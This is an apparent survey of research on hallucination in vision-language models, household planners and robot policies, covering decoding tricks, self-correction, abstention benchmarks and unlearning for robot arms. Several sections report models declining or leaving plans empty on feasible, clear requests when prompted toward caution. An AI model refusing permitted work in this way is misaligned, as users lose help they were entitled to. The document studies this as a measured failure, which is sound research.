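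Suppose a model is asked whether a picture contains a cup. It scores "no" at 1.0 and "yes" at 0.6 on the clean picture, and "no" at 2.0 and "yes" at 0.4 on a noisy copy. Doubling the clean scores and subtracting the noisy ones gives 0 for "no" and 0.8 for "yes". The probability of "yes" therefore rises from 40% to 69%, whether or not the picture contains a cup.

Whether this helps depends on which way the model was already leaning. Yin, Si and Wang tested LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable answer:

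| POPE questions | Accuracy | Answers of yes |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 87.1% → 88.6% | 39.2% → 46.4% |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9% → 78.0% | 54.0% → 63.3% |

The correct answer is yes for half of the questions in each set. The method moved the model's share of yes answers closer to half on the COCO questions and further from half on the others, where accuracy fell. The researchers report comparable gains from adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, which is not a cure for hallucination.

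They also object to the baseline. Leng and colleagues compared their method with random sampling, in which a model that gives "no" a 91% probability still answers "yes" 9% of the time. The rule that excludes improbable words prevents most of these unlikely answers, and so does greedy decoding. In Leng and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.3% on the random COCO questions with sampling and 87.7% with the full method. In the newer tests, it scored 87.1% with greedy decoding alone, so most of the gain can be achieved without the noisy picture.

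Yin, Si and Wang conclude that the gains are unrelated to reducing hallucination. Their conclusion is convincing for LLaVA-1.5 on yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't follow for descriptions, where the choice is between words such as "yellow" and "black". InstructBLIP's result is also hard to explain as a shift towards answering yes, although better sampling may account for some of it. The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how the method affects much stronger ones.

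Leng and colleagues had suggested blurring individual objects instead of the whole picture in contrastive decoding, and *Mask What Matters* (2026) proposes an object-aligned version of the method. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) uses contrastive decoding to diagnose failures of grounding. *CONCOR* (2026) is a benchmark that measures more than final scores, which is sensible because the POPE results could have come from changes unrelated to vision.

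### Checking an answer after writing it

A developer can also let the model answer and then check the answer for mistakes. Woodpecker does this with outside tools, while Volcano uses the model itself.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, divide the work into five steps. For the caption "A bucket, a mop and a wrench stand on the wet floor," they would go roughly as follows:

1. A language model picks out the main objects: bucket, mop, wrench and floor.
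2. It writes questions about them, such as whether there is a mop, how many there are and what colour the bucket is.
3. An object detector answers the questions about presence and number. A separate model trained to answer questions about images handles the rest.
4. The system turns the answers into statements, including "There is no mop."
5. The language model rewrites the caption to fit the statements, and adds coordinates so that a person can check each object in the picture.

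No retraining is necessary, and Bai and colleagues note that developers can build each step from ready-made models or hand-written rules.

Volcano is a version of LLaVA-1.5 that Lee and colleagues trained to criticise its own answers. It answers a question about a picture, critiques the answer while looking at the picture again, and writes a revision. It then compares the two answers and keeps the one it judges better. If it chooses the revision, it repeats the process, up to three times. In one example, it first called a pot red, then noted in its critique that the pot was silver. The picture showed red berries inside the pot.

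Volcano learned to do this from critiques by GPT-3.5, which couldn't see the pictures and worked from lists of objects and captions, as GPT-4 did for LRV-Instruction. If a caption didn't mention the leak in the kitchen, Volcano couldn't learn from the critique to look for it.

On MMHal-Bench, 49% of Volcano's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 55% for LLaVA-1.5 and 54% for Woodpecker. The benchmark has 96 questions, so the gap between Volcano and Woodpecker is about five answers. Lee and colleagues attribute this gap to Volcano's access to the image during correction, whereas Woodpecker's corrector receives only text. Their explanation is plausible, but such a small gap is weak evidence for it.

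In other tests by Lee and colleagues, Volcano's hallucination rate was already down to 52% without self-correction, so about half of its improvement came from the additional training. When Volcano always kept its revised answer, the rate rose to 56%, slightly worse than the original model's. Critique and revision helped only when the model could also reject a bad revision. Lee and colleagues infer that recognising a better answer is easier for a model than writing one.

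### When the checker makes the same mistake

A model that checks itself uses the same vision encoder both times. If the encoder has lost a detail, such as a trickle of water from a pipe, no critique can recover it. Lee and colleagues found that the self-correcting model Volcano attended more strongly to the image, and to more of it, when writing a critique than when writing its first answer. Self-correction may therefore work when the model has overlooked information that the encoder preserved. But attention patterns can't prove this, and they were measured only in cases where the revision had improved the answer.

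Outside tools have different weaknesses from the model's, which is their main advantage, but they limit how good the result can be. For each version of POPE, four models answered 300 questions about 50 images, with and without Woodpecker. On the random version their scores were:

| Model | Alone | With Woodpecker |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% | 85.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0% | 86.3% |
| Otter | 72.3% | 86.7% |
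| LLaVA | 86.0% | 87.7% |

The models' scores were 31 points apart before correction and within three points of each other afterward. On questions about whether an object exists, Woodpecker largely replaced the model's answer with the detector's, which greatly helps a poor model but adds little to one that already identifies objects as well as the detector. LLaVA gained more on the adversarial questions, where its own answers were worse, rising from 73.3% to 80.7%.

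On the 300 random questions, Woodpecker cut the number of absent objects that LLaVA reported as present from 18 to 5, but raised the number of present objects it missed from 24 to 32. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for captions, but it could be dangerous for a robot if one of the additional missed objects is a person in its way.

Correct output from a tool may also fail to change the model's answer, as happened with the simulated perfect detector in *MissingBench-Verified*. Developers who add a detector to an agent need to test whether the model follows the detector's output.

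### Shorter answers and slower agents

A model can hallucinate less simply by saying less. This is partly why LRV-Instruction's 30-word limit helps, and Yin and colleagues note that models trained on LRV-Instruction give less detailed descriptions. Evasive answers can also score well on MMHal-Bench, as noted earlier. A lower hallucination rate is therefore good evidence of better vision only if the answers remain as informative as before.

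Vagueness is a particular problem for agents. A caption that omits a wrench can still be correct, but an agent sent to fetch the wrench fails if its model doesn't mention it. An agent should stop when an instruction has a false premise, such as a missing object, but if its model abstains too readily, it will also stop when the object is there.

Training adds no computation once the model is in use, but contrastive decoding roughly doubles it, because it processes two versions of the image and computes two sets of scores for every token. Volcano took 5.8 seconds per answer, compared with 2.7 seconds for LLaVA-1.5. At that rate, checking its perception at each of 20 steps would delay an agent by about a minute, and the scene might change in that time. Developers can limit the delay by checking only before actions that are hard to undo.

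### Which errors improve, and in which models

Most of the evidence for these methods concerns objects and their attributes. LRV-Instruction has no category for misread scenes. Leng and colleagues tested contrastive decoding mainly on presence, number, colour and position, and found little benefit for position. Woodpecker starts from the objects in a sentence, so it would probably remove the invented mop but leave the claim that the kitchen "has just had a good clean". Every object in that claim is present, and the detector would not check for a leak because the sentence doesn't mention one.

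MMHal-Bench allows a rough comparison of the two forms for factually augmented RLHF and Volcano. The table shows average ratings before and after each method, from scores that Lee and colleagues published:

| Method and model size | Absent object | Environment | Holistic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented RLHF, 7B | 2.08 → 1.83 | 2.17 → 2.25 | 1.17 → 1.75 |
| Augmented RLHF, 13B | 1.75 → 2.67 | 3.83 → 3.25 | 1.50 → 2.25 |
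| Volcano, 7B | 1.25 → 2.42 | 3.17 → 3.75 | 1.50 → 1.33 |
| Volcano, 13B | 2.00 → 1.75 | 3.33 → 3.75 | 2.58 → 2.75 |

Each average covers 12 questions, so one answer can change it by half a point. With both methods, ratings for absent objects rose sharply at one model size and fell at the other. Volcano improved on questions about settings at both sizes, and augmented RLHF improved on holistic descriptions, but the gains are too small to show that either method reduces scene misrepresentation.

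There is even less evidence about strong models. Woodpecker's results suggest that a 2023 detector would add little to a model that already answers more than 90% of POPE questions correctly, and could introduce new errors. Contrastive decoding needs the scores for all candidate words, and companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide the full set. The training methods are easier to apply to strong models, and the 2026 work on declining to answer shows that negative examples still change a newer model's behaviour, although that model was also small.

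Better vision may have reduced hallucination as much as any of these methods. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that higher-resolution images reduce hallucination, because a model that can detect small objects relies less on guessing. Higher resolution doesn't help when the object is outside the frame or when the instruction assumes something false, and both are common for an agent moving through a building.

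## Household planners asked to use objects that are not there

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put the knives in the dishwasher, and the kitchen has no dishwasher. The robot should report this and stop. If it plans as though there were one, it may leave sharp knives in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use this example in *HEAL* to explain why they tested 12 language models as household planners. Their 2,574 prompts come from two simulated household environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and in each prompt the task doesn't match the scene in some way.

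### From a scene to a goal

The planners in this study don't control a robot directly. They turn a request into a formal goal, which other software would then turn into actions. Take a request to find the basket of clothes, put the soap and clothes into the washing machine, and turn it on. It passes through three steps:

1. A scene parser lists the objects in view, with the current state of each and the states it could have. The washing machine, for instance, is off and could be on.
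2. The language model receives this list together with the request.
3. It writes a goal in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must become true and in what order. One part of the goal concerns the states of single objects (the washing machine is on). The other concerns relations between objects (the soap is inside the washing machine, and so are the clothes).

A false object in the goal carries over into every later step. The model receives a correct list instead of a photograph, so it can't have misread an image. Most of the study therefore tests whether a planner sticks to an accurate description of the scene, not whether it can produce one.

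### Four ways to make the task and the scene disagree

Chakraborty and colleagues took prompts from an existing benchmark and changed either the request or the list of objects. For the laundry task, the changes look roughly like this:

| Change | What the planner receives | What counts as a hallucination | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added distractor | A request that mentions a dishwasher, which the scene lacks | A goal that includes the dishwasher | The original goal |
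| Removed object | A list without the washing machine | A goal that includes the washing machine | No goal |
| Synonyms | A list with a "washer" and "detergent" | A goal that refers to a "washing machine" or "soap" | The original goal |
| Contradiction | A list with only a table, a cupboard and a plate | A goal that includes any of the missing objects | No goal |

These errors are not equally serious. In one distractor example, the request is to place books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, but there is no printer. The model adds a goal of not touching it, which counts as a hallucination, but the robot would still shelve the books correctly. Synonym errors are naming errors, since a model that writes "bucket" for "pail" has identified the right object. They could still stop a robot if the next program looks for a bucket in the list and finds none. Removed objects and contradictions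 are most like the missing dishwasher, because the planner should decline the request in both cases.

### How often planners used the missing objects

The main measure is CHAIR, here the share of objects mentioned in the goals that are false. The table gives it for some of the models in VirtualHome:

| Model | Unchanged prompt | Distractor | Removed object | Synonyms | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
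| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 16.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
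| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |

Almost every model looks reliable on unchanged prompts, so a test made only of feasible tasks would have missed the problem. The stronger models also ignored most distractors, but nearly all of them failed on contradictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and had the most trouble with synonyms.

CHAIR can mislead here because the score depends on how many real objects a model also mentions. A goal with one missing object and three real ones scores 25%, while a goal with only the missing object scores 100%. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore adapted POPE to measure the share of missing objects that appear in the goals. In the contradiction condition in VirtualHome, GPT-4o included 61% of the missing objects in its goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 20%.

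The second measure matters even more in BEHAVIOR, where Gemma-2-9B had a CHAIR score of 73% under contradiction but used only 20% of the missing objects. The score was apparently high because the model mentioned few real objects. Rates in BEHAVIOR were generally lower, probably because its requests are closer to the final goal. A typical one asks the robot to place a modem under a table. In VirtualHome, a request to write an email requires the model to work out that it needs a computer and a keyboard, and a model used to filling such gaps may also add objects that don't exist.

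In VirtualHome, thinking before answering lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates on feasible tasks, which had distractors or synonyms. On infeasible tasks, it raised the error rate for removed objects and doubled it for contradictions. The second measure also rose under contradiction, where the model used 62% of missing objects with thinking and 47% without. This resembles the result on *PVFH-Bench*, where reasoning did most harm when the question presupposed an absent object. The VirtualHome result comes from only one model, though, and the smaller reasoning models in the study gave mixed results.

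The written reasoning of those smaller models shows how the error arises. One model wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, but included it on the grounds that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". The inference is plausible, since a robot's list covers only what its camera has seen and the washing machine may be in the next room. But the model wrote the guess into the goal as a fact, without indicating to the next program that the machine had to be found first.

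### Adding a picture and pointing out the mistake

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a small test with pictures, using three MLLMs and only the distractor prompts. The other changes alter the scene itself, so they would have needed new images from the simulator. The figures are the share of absent objects that appeared in the goals:

| Model | Image only | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
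| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 46.9% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 33.0% | 24.1% |

All three models did best with both sources. The researchers suggest that the models check one source against the other, which is plausible, but the models might also benefit from receiving the same facts twice. The comparison between the first two columns may matter more for a robot, since the models did slightly worse when they had to find the objects themselves. The text-only figures in the rest of the study could therefore overstate how well planners that work from a camera would perform.

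Three text models also had a chance to correct their goals. One kind of feedback stated only that the answer was inconsistent with the scene. The other, adapted from Woodpecker, named the false objects, as in "The scene does not contain a washing machine." The table again shows the share of absent objects used:

| Model | Distractor: first answer | Distractor: objects named | Contradiction: first answer | Contradiction: general feedback | Contradiction: objects named |
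|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5% | 0.0% | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.0% | 5.3% | 66.8% | 60.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.7% | 0.3% | 70.7% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

Telling the models which objects were missing almost eliminated the distractor errors, where a model could delete the dishwasher and keep the rest of its goal. In the contradiction cases, no part of the goal could be kept, and the models still used a quarter or more of the missing objects. The test also assumes that something else has already identified the missing objects. A developer with such a reliable list could have a program reject the goal without asking the model again.

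### Goals that mention only real objects

Such a program would miss another kind of failure. When the scene contained a bathroom and a shower but no washing machine, a planner asked to turn on the washing machine turned on the shower. Asked to pick up a cat and rub it, a planner wrote that there was no cat and the task was impossible, then set the goal of picking up some clothes. Every object in these goals exists, so neither goal contains a hallucination by the study's definition, but the robot would still do something nobody asked for.

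Chakraborty and colleagues measured how common this was by taking the answers without hallucinations and counting those that declined or left the goal empty. Ideally, all of them would:

| Model | Declined, removed object | Declined, contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.1% | 19.0% |
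| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 17.3% |

In the contradiction tests, when Mistral Large avoided the missing objects, it still set some other goal about five times in six. The figures for removed objects are harder to interpret. If only the soap is missing, some people would want the robot to wash the clothes anyway, and asking the user might be better than either setting a goal or refusing.

On ordinary tasks with unchanged prompts, the hallucination-free goals of these five models matched the reference goals with F1 scores of only 26% to 43%. A low hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence that a planner is ready to use.

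The study covers only the written goal. Nobody executed the plans, so it can't show how often a later program would have caught the error or what a robot would have done. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the tests exclude errors in number, attributes and position.

### Newer planners and instructions they should question

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested newer models with real photographs. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, has 6,069 instructions for 1,250 images from five collections, mostly of robots and household scenes. In every case the right response is abstention: the robot should decline, report the problem or ask for clarification. The instructions fall into eight categories:

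- an absent object ("Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view)
- several objects that fit the description
- too little information ("Move that over there")
- a personal preference, such as the user's favourite drink
- a physical impossibility, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup
- a sense the robot lacks, such as smell
- contradictory demands, such as handing over a block without touching it
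- a state that already holds, such as turning off a monitor that is off

Claude Sonnet 4.6 first described each image in a fixed format. Fixed rules then picked out suitable objects, and templates turned them into instructions. This makes the instructions easy to audit, but an object that Claude overlooked could be labelled as absent.

GPT-5.4 Mini judged whether each response abstained or acted, and it agreed with human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200. The abstention rates were:

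| Model | All instructions | Absent object | Several matching objects | State already holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% | 15.5% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% | 7.6% |

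Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google built for planning robot tasks, did worse than the related general-purpose model. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions all abstained on 12% to 15% of instructions, so size made little difference. Using the highest reasoning setting with GPT-5.4 Mini lowered its abstention rate from 14.2% to 9.8% overall, and from 12.7% to 4.6% for absent objects.

Some of the responses counted as failures are sensible or at least harmless. If two red bowls stand on a table and the user asks for a red bowl, either may be acceptable. Turning off a monitor that is already off is pointless but harmless. Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini sort GPT-5.4's failures by type. In 287 of them, GPT-5.4 planned to look around for the missing object and pick it up once found, which is reasonable for a robot that can move and sees only part of the room. In another 430, it invented a target,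 such as a red card beside a box, and planned to pick it up. These are object hallucinations in the sense used here, and they make up about 8% of the responses in which GPT-5.4 failed to abstain. In the largest group, with 964 responses, it chose arbitrarily between possible targets.

The low rates also depend on the prompt, which told the model to respond as "the robot attempting to complete the task" and did not mention that it could decline. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy stating when to abstain, the rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics-ER and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding worked examples as well brought the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%. So the models could recognise most of these problems when told to look for them. But the policy listed much the same categories as the benchmark, so it may work less well on problems it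 doesn't list.

### The cost of abstaining too often

RoboAbstention contains no feasible instructions, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark can't show whether the new prompts moved the models toward refusing everything.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,636 questions that a robot should not answer with 1,636 that it can, all about indoor scenes recorded on video. For example, a robot that hasn't been to the bathroom should not answer a question about whether the floor there is wet. If it replies that the floor is dry, it could cause a fall. Such questions are common. When 50 people wrote 500 questions about similar videos for the study, 32.4% lacked the context needed for an answer.

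The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.8% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 91.2% for people. Prompts that encouraged abstention helped on those questions but damaged the rest. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the published precision and recall imply the following:

| Prompt | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it could have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.6% | 8.6% |
| General advice to abstain | 75.9% | 57.6% |
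| Detailed advice to abstain | 61.9% | 41.2% |

Overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain stayed at about 60% throughout. The prompt made the model more cautious but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. In a second setting, where the agent explored the building before answering, the detailed prompt made it abstain on almost every question. The agents Yeke and colleagues prompted are stronger and may have handled feasible tasks better, but confirming this would require testing them on both feasible and infeasible tasks.

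Fine-tuning improved the results more, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly deciding whether to abstain 86.5% of the time. But a version trained without any images did equally well, and a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 85.9%. The models had learned that questions containing words such as "who" usually call for abstention. This doesn't help with a request such as "bring me the magazine", whose wording is the same whether or not there is a magazine.

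Robots can also fail to act on requests that people would find clear. In *VagueBench*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) took detailed household instructions and removed the details a person wouldn't need, so "Heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread". Human checkers confirmed that each short version still had one clear meaning. Across 1,303 pairs of instructions and six agents, success fell by an average of 19.65% with the short versions, and the share of empty plans rose by 54.10%. Both figures are relative changes, so they don't show how common empty plans were. An empty plan may mean that the agent broke down rather than chose to decline. Either way, the request was clear, so a developer who counted every empty plan as caution would be rewarding some of these failures.

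A fair test therefore needs feasible and infeasible versions of the same task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired tasks to score together the decision to act and the decision to abstain, for language-model agents in general. It also points out that an agent may discover the reason to abstain only after it has begun the task and taken some irreversible actions, a problem that question-answering tests leave out.

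### Searching before reporting that an object is missing

A robot often can't tell from one view whether an object is absent. In the benchmark *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it has to go and look. The name stands for vision-and-language navigation with a "not found" option. People do send robots to the wrong place. Su and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants misremembered an object's location in about one of every seven trials.

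The benchmark uses panoramic photographs of real buildings. An agent moves from one viewpoint to the next, then either stops at the object or reports that it is not there. Each feasible instruction has an infeasible counterpart with the same starting point and room. For example, an instruction to go to the laundry room and turn off the exhaust fan becomes one to go there and sit on the stool, although the room has no stool. A language model proposed the new object, and an object detector checked every view of the room for it. Human reviewers checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2% of those.

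The main score, REV-SPL, is meant to stop an agent from profiting by giving up at the door:

$$\text{REV-SPL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i S^r_i \, S^d_i \, C_i \, E_i, \qquad E_i = \text{the smaller of } \frac{p_i}{\ell_i} \text{ and } \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}$$

For each task $i$, $S^r_i$ is 1 if the agent reached the right room and $S^d_i$ is 1 if it made the right decision. $C_i$ is the share of the room's objects that it saw, $p_i$ is the length of its search, and $\ell_i$ is the length of a reference search. Suppose an agent correctly reports that there is no stool. If it saw 80% of the objects but its search was twice the reference length, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it saw half of the objects in half the reference length, it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One drawback is that on feasible tasks, an agent that spots the fan from the doorway loses points for not inspecting the rest of the room, even though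 it had no reason to.

These are the results in ten buildings that the agents had not seen in training. The last column is the second divided by the first:

| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | REV-SPL | Correct decisions among those that reached the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 63% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 66% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 3.2% | 47% |
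| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 22.0% | 1.5% | 56% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 6.1% | 64% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 5.6% | 66% |

DUET is a navigation model trained on example routes, while the next three agents rely on general-purpose models. DUET had no way to report a missing object, so Su and colleagues added "not found" to its possible actions and trained it on example searches. They found that this training can make an agent give up too early, because many different routes through a room are reasonable and the examples don't mark when a search is complete. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for premature "not found" reports, but DUET saw only 69.5% of the objects in the room on average.

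In ROAM, the researchers' own system, DUET finds the room and a language model then directs the search, using an object detector and an estimate of how much open floor lies in each direction. This raised coverage to 82% but hardly improved the decision about whether an instruction was feasible. Half of the instructions are infeasible, so an agent that always gave the same answer after reaching the room would be right about half the time. Even the best agents were right only about two thirds of the time.

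ROAM also reported some objects missing when they were there. With GPT-3.5, 55.7% of these errors came from failing to reach the right room, 31.0% from uncertain recognition and 13.3% from poor control of the search. A more cautious language model would do little to prevent failures to reach the right room. The language models in the table are old, and newer ones may search and recognise objects better.

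In *VLN-NF*, the task ends when the agent reports "not found". This is safer than bringing the wrong object but doesn't help the user much. A person sent for a plate that isn't in the kitchen would try the dining room or ask where else to look. Su and colleagues leave both options to future work.

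## Robot arms that act on absent or ungrasped objects

The planners in the previous section wrote down a goal, so a person or a program could read it and notice the missing washing machine. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy skips that step and maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies, including π0.5, which takes pictures from a main camera and another on the robot's wrist. It computes ten small movements, carries out five, then takes new pictures and computes ten more.

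A robot arm's policy can choose movements without describing what is on the table. If the gripper closes on an empty spot, researchers have to infer the cause from the movement, which several faults can produce. The policy may have misread the image, or it may have repeated a movement from training without checking that the object was there.

### Moving, replacing and removing the target

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks that most VLA developers use to report their scores. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start. A policy could therefore do well by memorising movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, checked for this by changing one part of each task at a time:

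- the look of the objects, such as their colour or size
- the wording of the instruction, such as "grab" for "pick up"
- the positions of the objects
- the task itself, using other objects and actions that also appear in training
- the surroundings

One group of ten tasks asks the robot to put a grocery item in a basket. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts per task, averaged from the paper's figures for each task because some of its printed averages don't match them:

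| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Look of the objects | 98.5% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Wording | 98.4% | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| Positions | 0% | 2.0% | 17.4% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Surroundings | 0% | 29.6% | 72.6% |

Nearly every attempt failed when the objects were moved or the robot was asked for something else, although the policies look robust in the first three rows. π0.5's average of 17.4% comes from three of the ten items. It succeeded every time with the barbecue sauce, about half the time with the butter and 20% of the time with the ketchup, but never with the other seven.

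Later tests don't support the claim that performance always falls to zero. Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 on three of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, and it succeeded on average 31.7% of the time when objects were moved and 29.6% when tasks were changed. Both rates are still far below the 90% or more that such policies score on the original tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also ran trials in which the policy's usual behaviour would make no sense. When they removed the target object, the arm still followed nearly the same path towards the object's usual position. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm tried to pick up the soup. In another trial, they left the dressing in place but replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the arm still put the dressing in the basket.

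Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies recall fixed movements and don't understand the task. The nonsense trial supports this, because "xxx" names no object to look for. The removed-target trial is more ambiguous, since an arm would also reach for the usual place if the policy wrongly perceived an object there. Zhou and colleagues present these trials as example images without success rates or counts, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

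### Carrying on with an empty gripper

An earlier section suggested that a robot reaching for an invented mop would at least get a signal that something was wrong when its gripper closed on air. Some policies ignore that signal. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied policies that continue as though they had achieved something they had not, which the paper calls state hallucination. It takes three forms:

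- In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in free space without touching the target.
- In a transport hallucination, the gripper stays closed after a failed grasp and moves towards the destination without the object.
- In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination although it isn't holding the target.

Moving an empty gripper to the destination after the object has slipped out is a hallucination, but the failed grasp itself is not.

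The researchers labelled these events using the true positions of objects in simulation and by observation on real robots. They sorted each attempt, or rollout, by outcome. A clean success completes the task without a hallucination. A hallucination failure contains at least one hallucination and does not complete the task. Any other failure is a non-hallucination failure. The published figures imply a fourth outcome, in which the policy hallucinated but recovered and finished the task.

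They tested OpenVLA on tasks with altered lighting and backgrounds, and π0.5 in simulated kitchens. The table shows how the rollouts divide before and after the researchers applied their remedy, SOUL:

| Outcome | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with SOUL | π0.5 | π0.5 with SOUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 16.0% | 52.0% | 39.0% | 52.4% |
| Success after a hallucination | 10.0% | 6.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
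| Hallucination failure | 60.0% | 38.0% | 37.1% | 21.0% |
| Other failure | 14.0% | 4.0% | 21.0% | 24.7% |

Before the remedy, most of each policy's failures involved a hallucination. The two policies were tested on different tasks, so the table can't show which is more prone to hallucination. The percentages are consistent with samples of just 50 rollouts for OpenVLA and 105 for π0.5, so small differences are unreliable.

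Grasp hallucinations were the most common, occurring in 70% of OpenVLA's rollouts, compared with 38% for transport and 16% for place. For π0.5, the rates were 39.0%, 7.6% and 1.9%. Closing the gripper too early is weak evidence of a false belief, because an arm that stops two centimetres short of a cup may simply have aimed badly. Transport hallucinations, in which the arm carries nothing across the table, are better evidence, and they were frequent in OpenVLA but fairly rare in π0.5.

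### Attention patterns and the remedy

Lee and colleagues compared the policies' attention just before events such as a grasp. Attention was concentrated on the target and the gripper in clean successes, but was weaker there and more spread out over the background in hallucination failures. This pattern fits false perception, but attention to the object might also be weak when a policy is repeating a memorised movement.

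They then looked for a more specific internal sign using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers recorded each feature's activity separately for regions of the picture, such as the gripper or the target. They scored each feature by how much more active it was in hallucination failures than in the other two outcomes:

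$$s^{\text{hall}} = m_{\text{HF}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_{\text{CS}} + m_{\text{NF}})$$

Here $m$ is the feature's average peak activity in hallucination failures (HF), clean successes (CS) and non-hallucination failures (NF). If the averages were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the score would be 0.6. Some high-scoring features became active around the moment of the hallucination and showed little activity in clean successes.

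SOUL uses these features to retrain the policy. It selects five that are associated with hallucination failures and weak in the other outcomes, and five associated with clean successes. It then adjusts a small set of added weights to suppress the first five and strengthen the others. Averaged over the two simulated settings, the share of rollouts with any hallucination fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and clean successes rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. A cruder method, which trained the policy to avoid the actions it took in failed rollouts, made hallucinations more frequent and reduced overall success to zero for OpenVLA and to 4.8% for π0.5.

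In 50 rollouts across both policies on a real Franka arm, SOUL raised clean success by an average of 20 percentage points and reduced hallucination failures by 22. However, about 11% of the behaviours that had been successful or free of hallucination before the retraining did not stay that way.

The improvement suggests that the selected features, or something closely linked to them, contribute to the error, but it doesn't show what they represent. A feature that is active when the gripper closes on air might encode either a false belief that the gripper holds a cup or the next step in a familiar sequence.

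### False perception or a remembered movement

"Hallucination" implies that the policy has represented something that isn't there. The label would be misleading if the policy never used the camera. The failure would then resemble the answers that models give about images they never received, which come from the language prior.

However, VLA policies do use their cameras. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and another policy, GR00T, which both succeeded on most tasks under normal conditions. When the wrist camera's picture was replaced with a black image, success fell to 13.1% for π0.5 and 12.2% for GR00T. A black image is unlike anything in training, so it could disrupt even a policy that normally makes little use of the view. Freezing the picture is a better test because the frozen frame is an ordinary image. With the wrist view frozen, the policies' commands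 stayed almost identical to normal for the first 20 steps. By steps 50 to 79, they had almost nothing in common with the normal commands, whereas a policy replaying a fixed movement would have kept issuing the same commands as normal.

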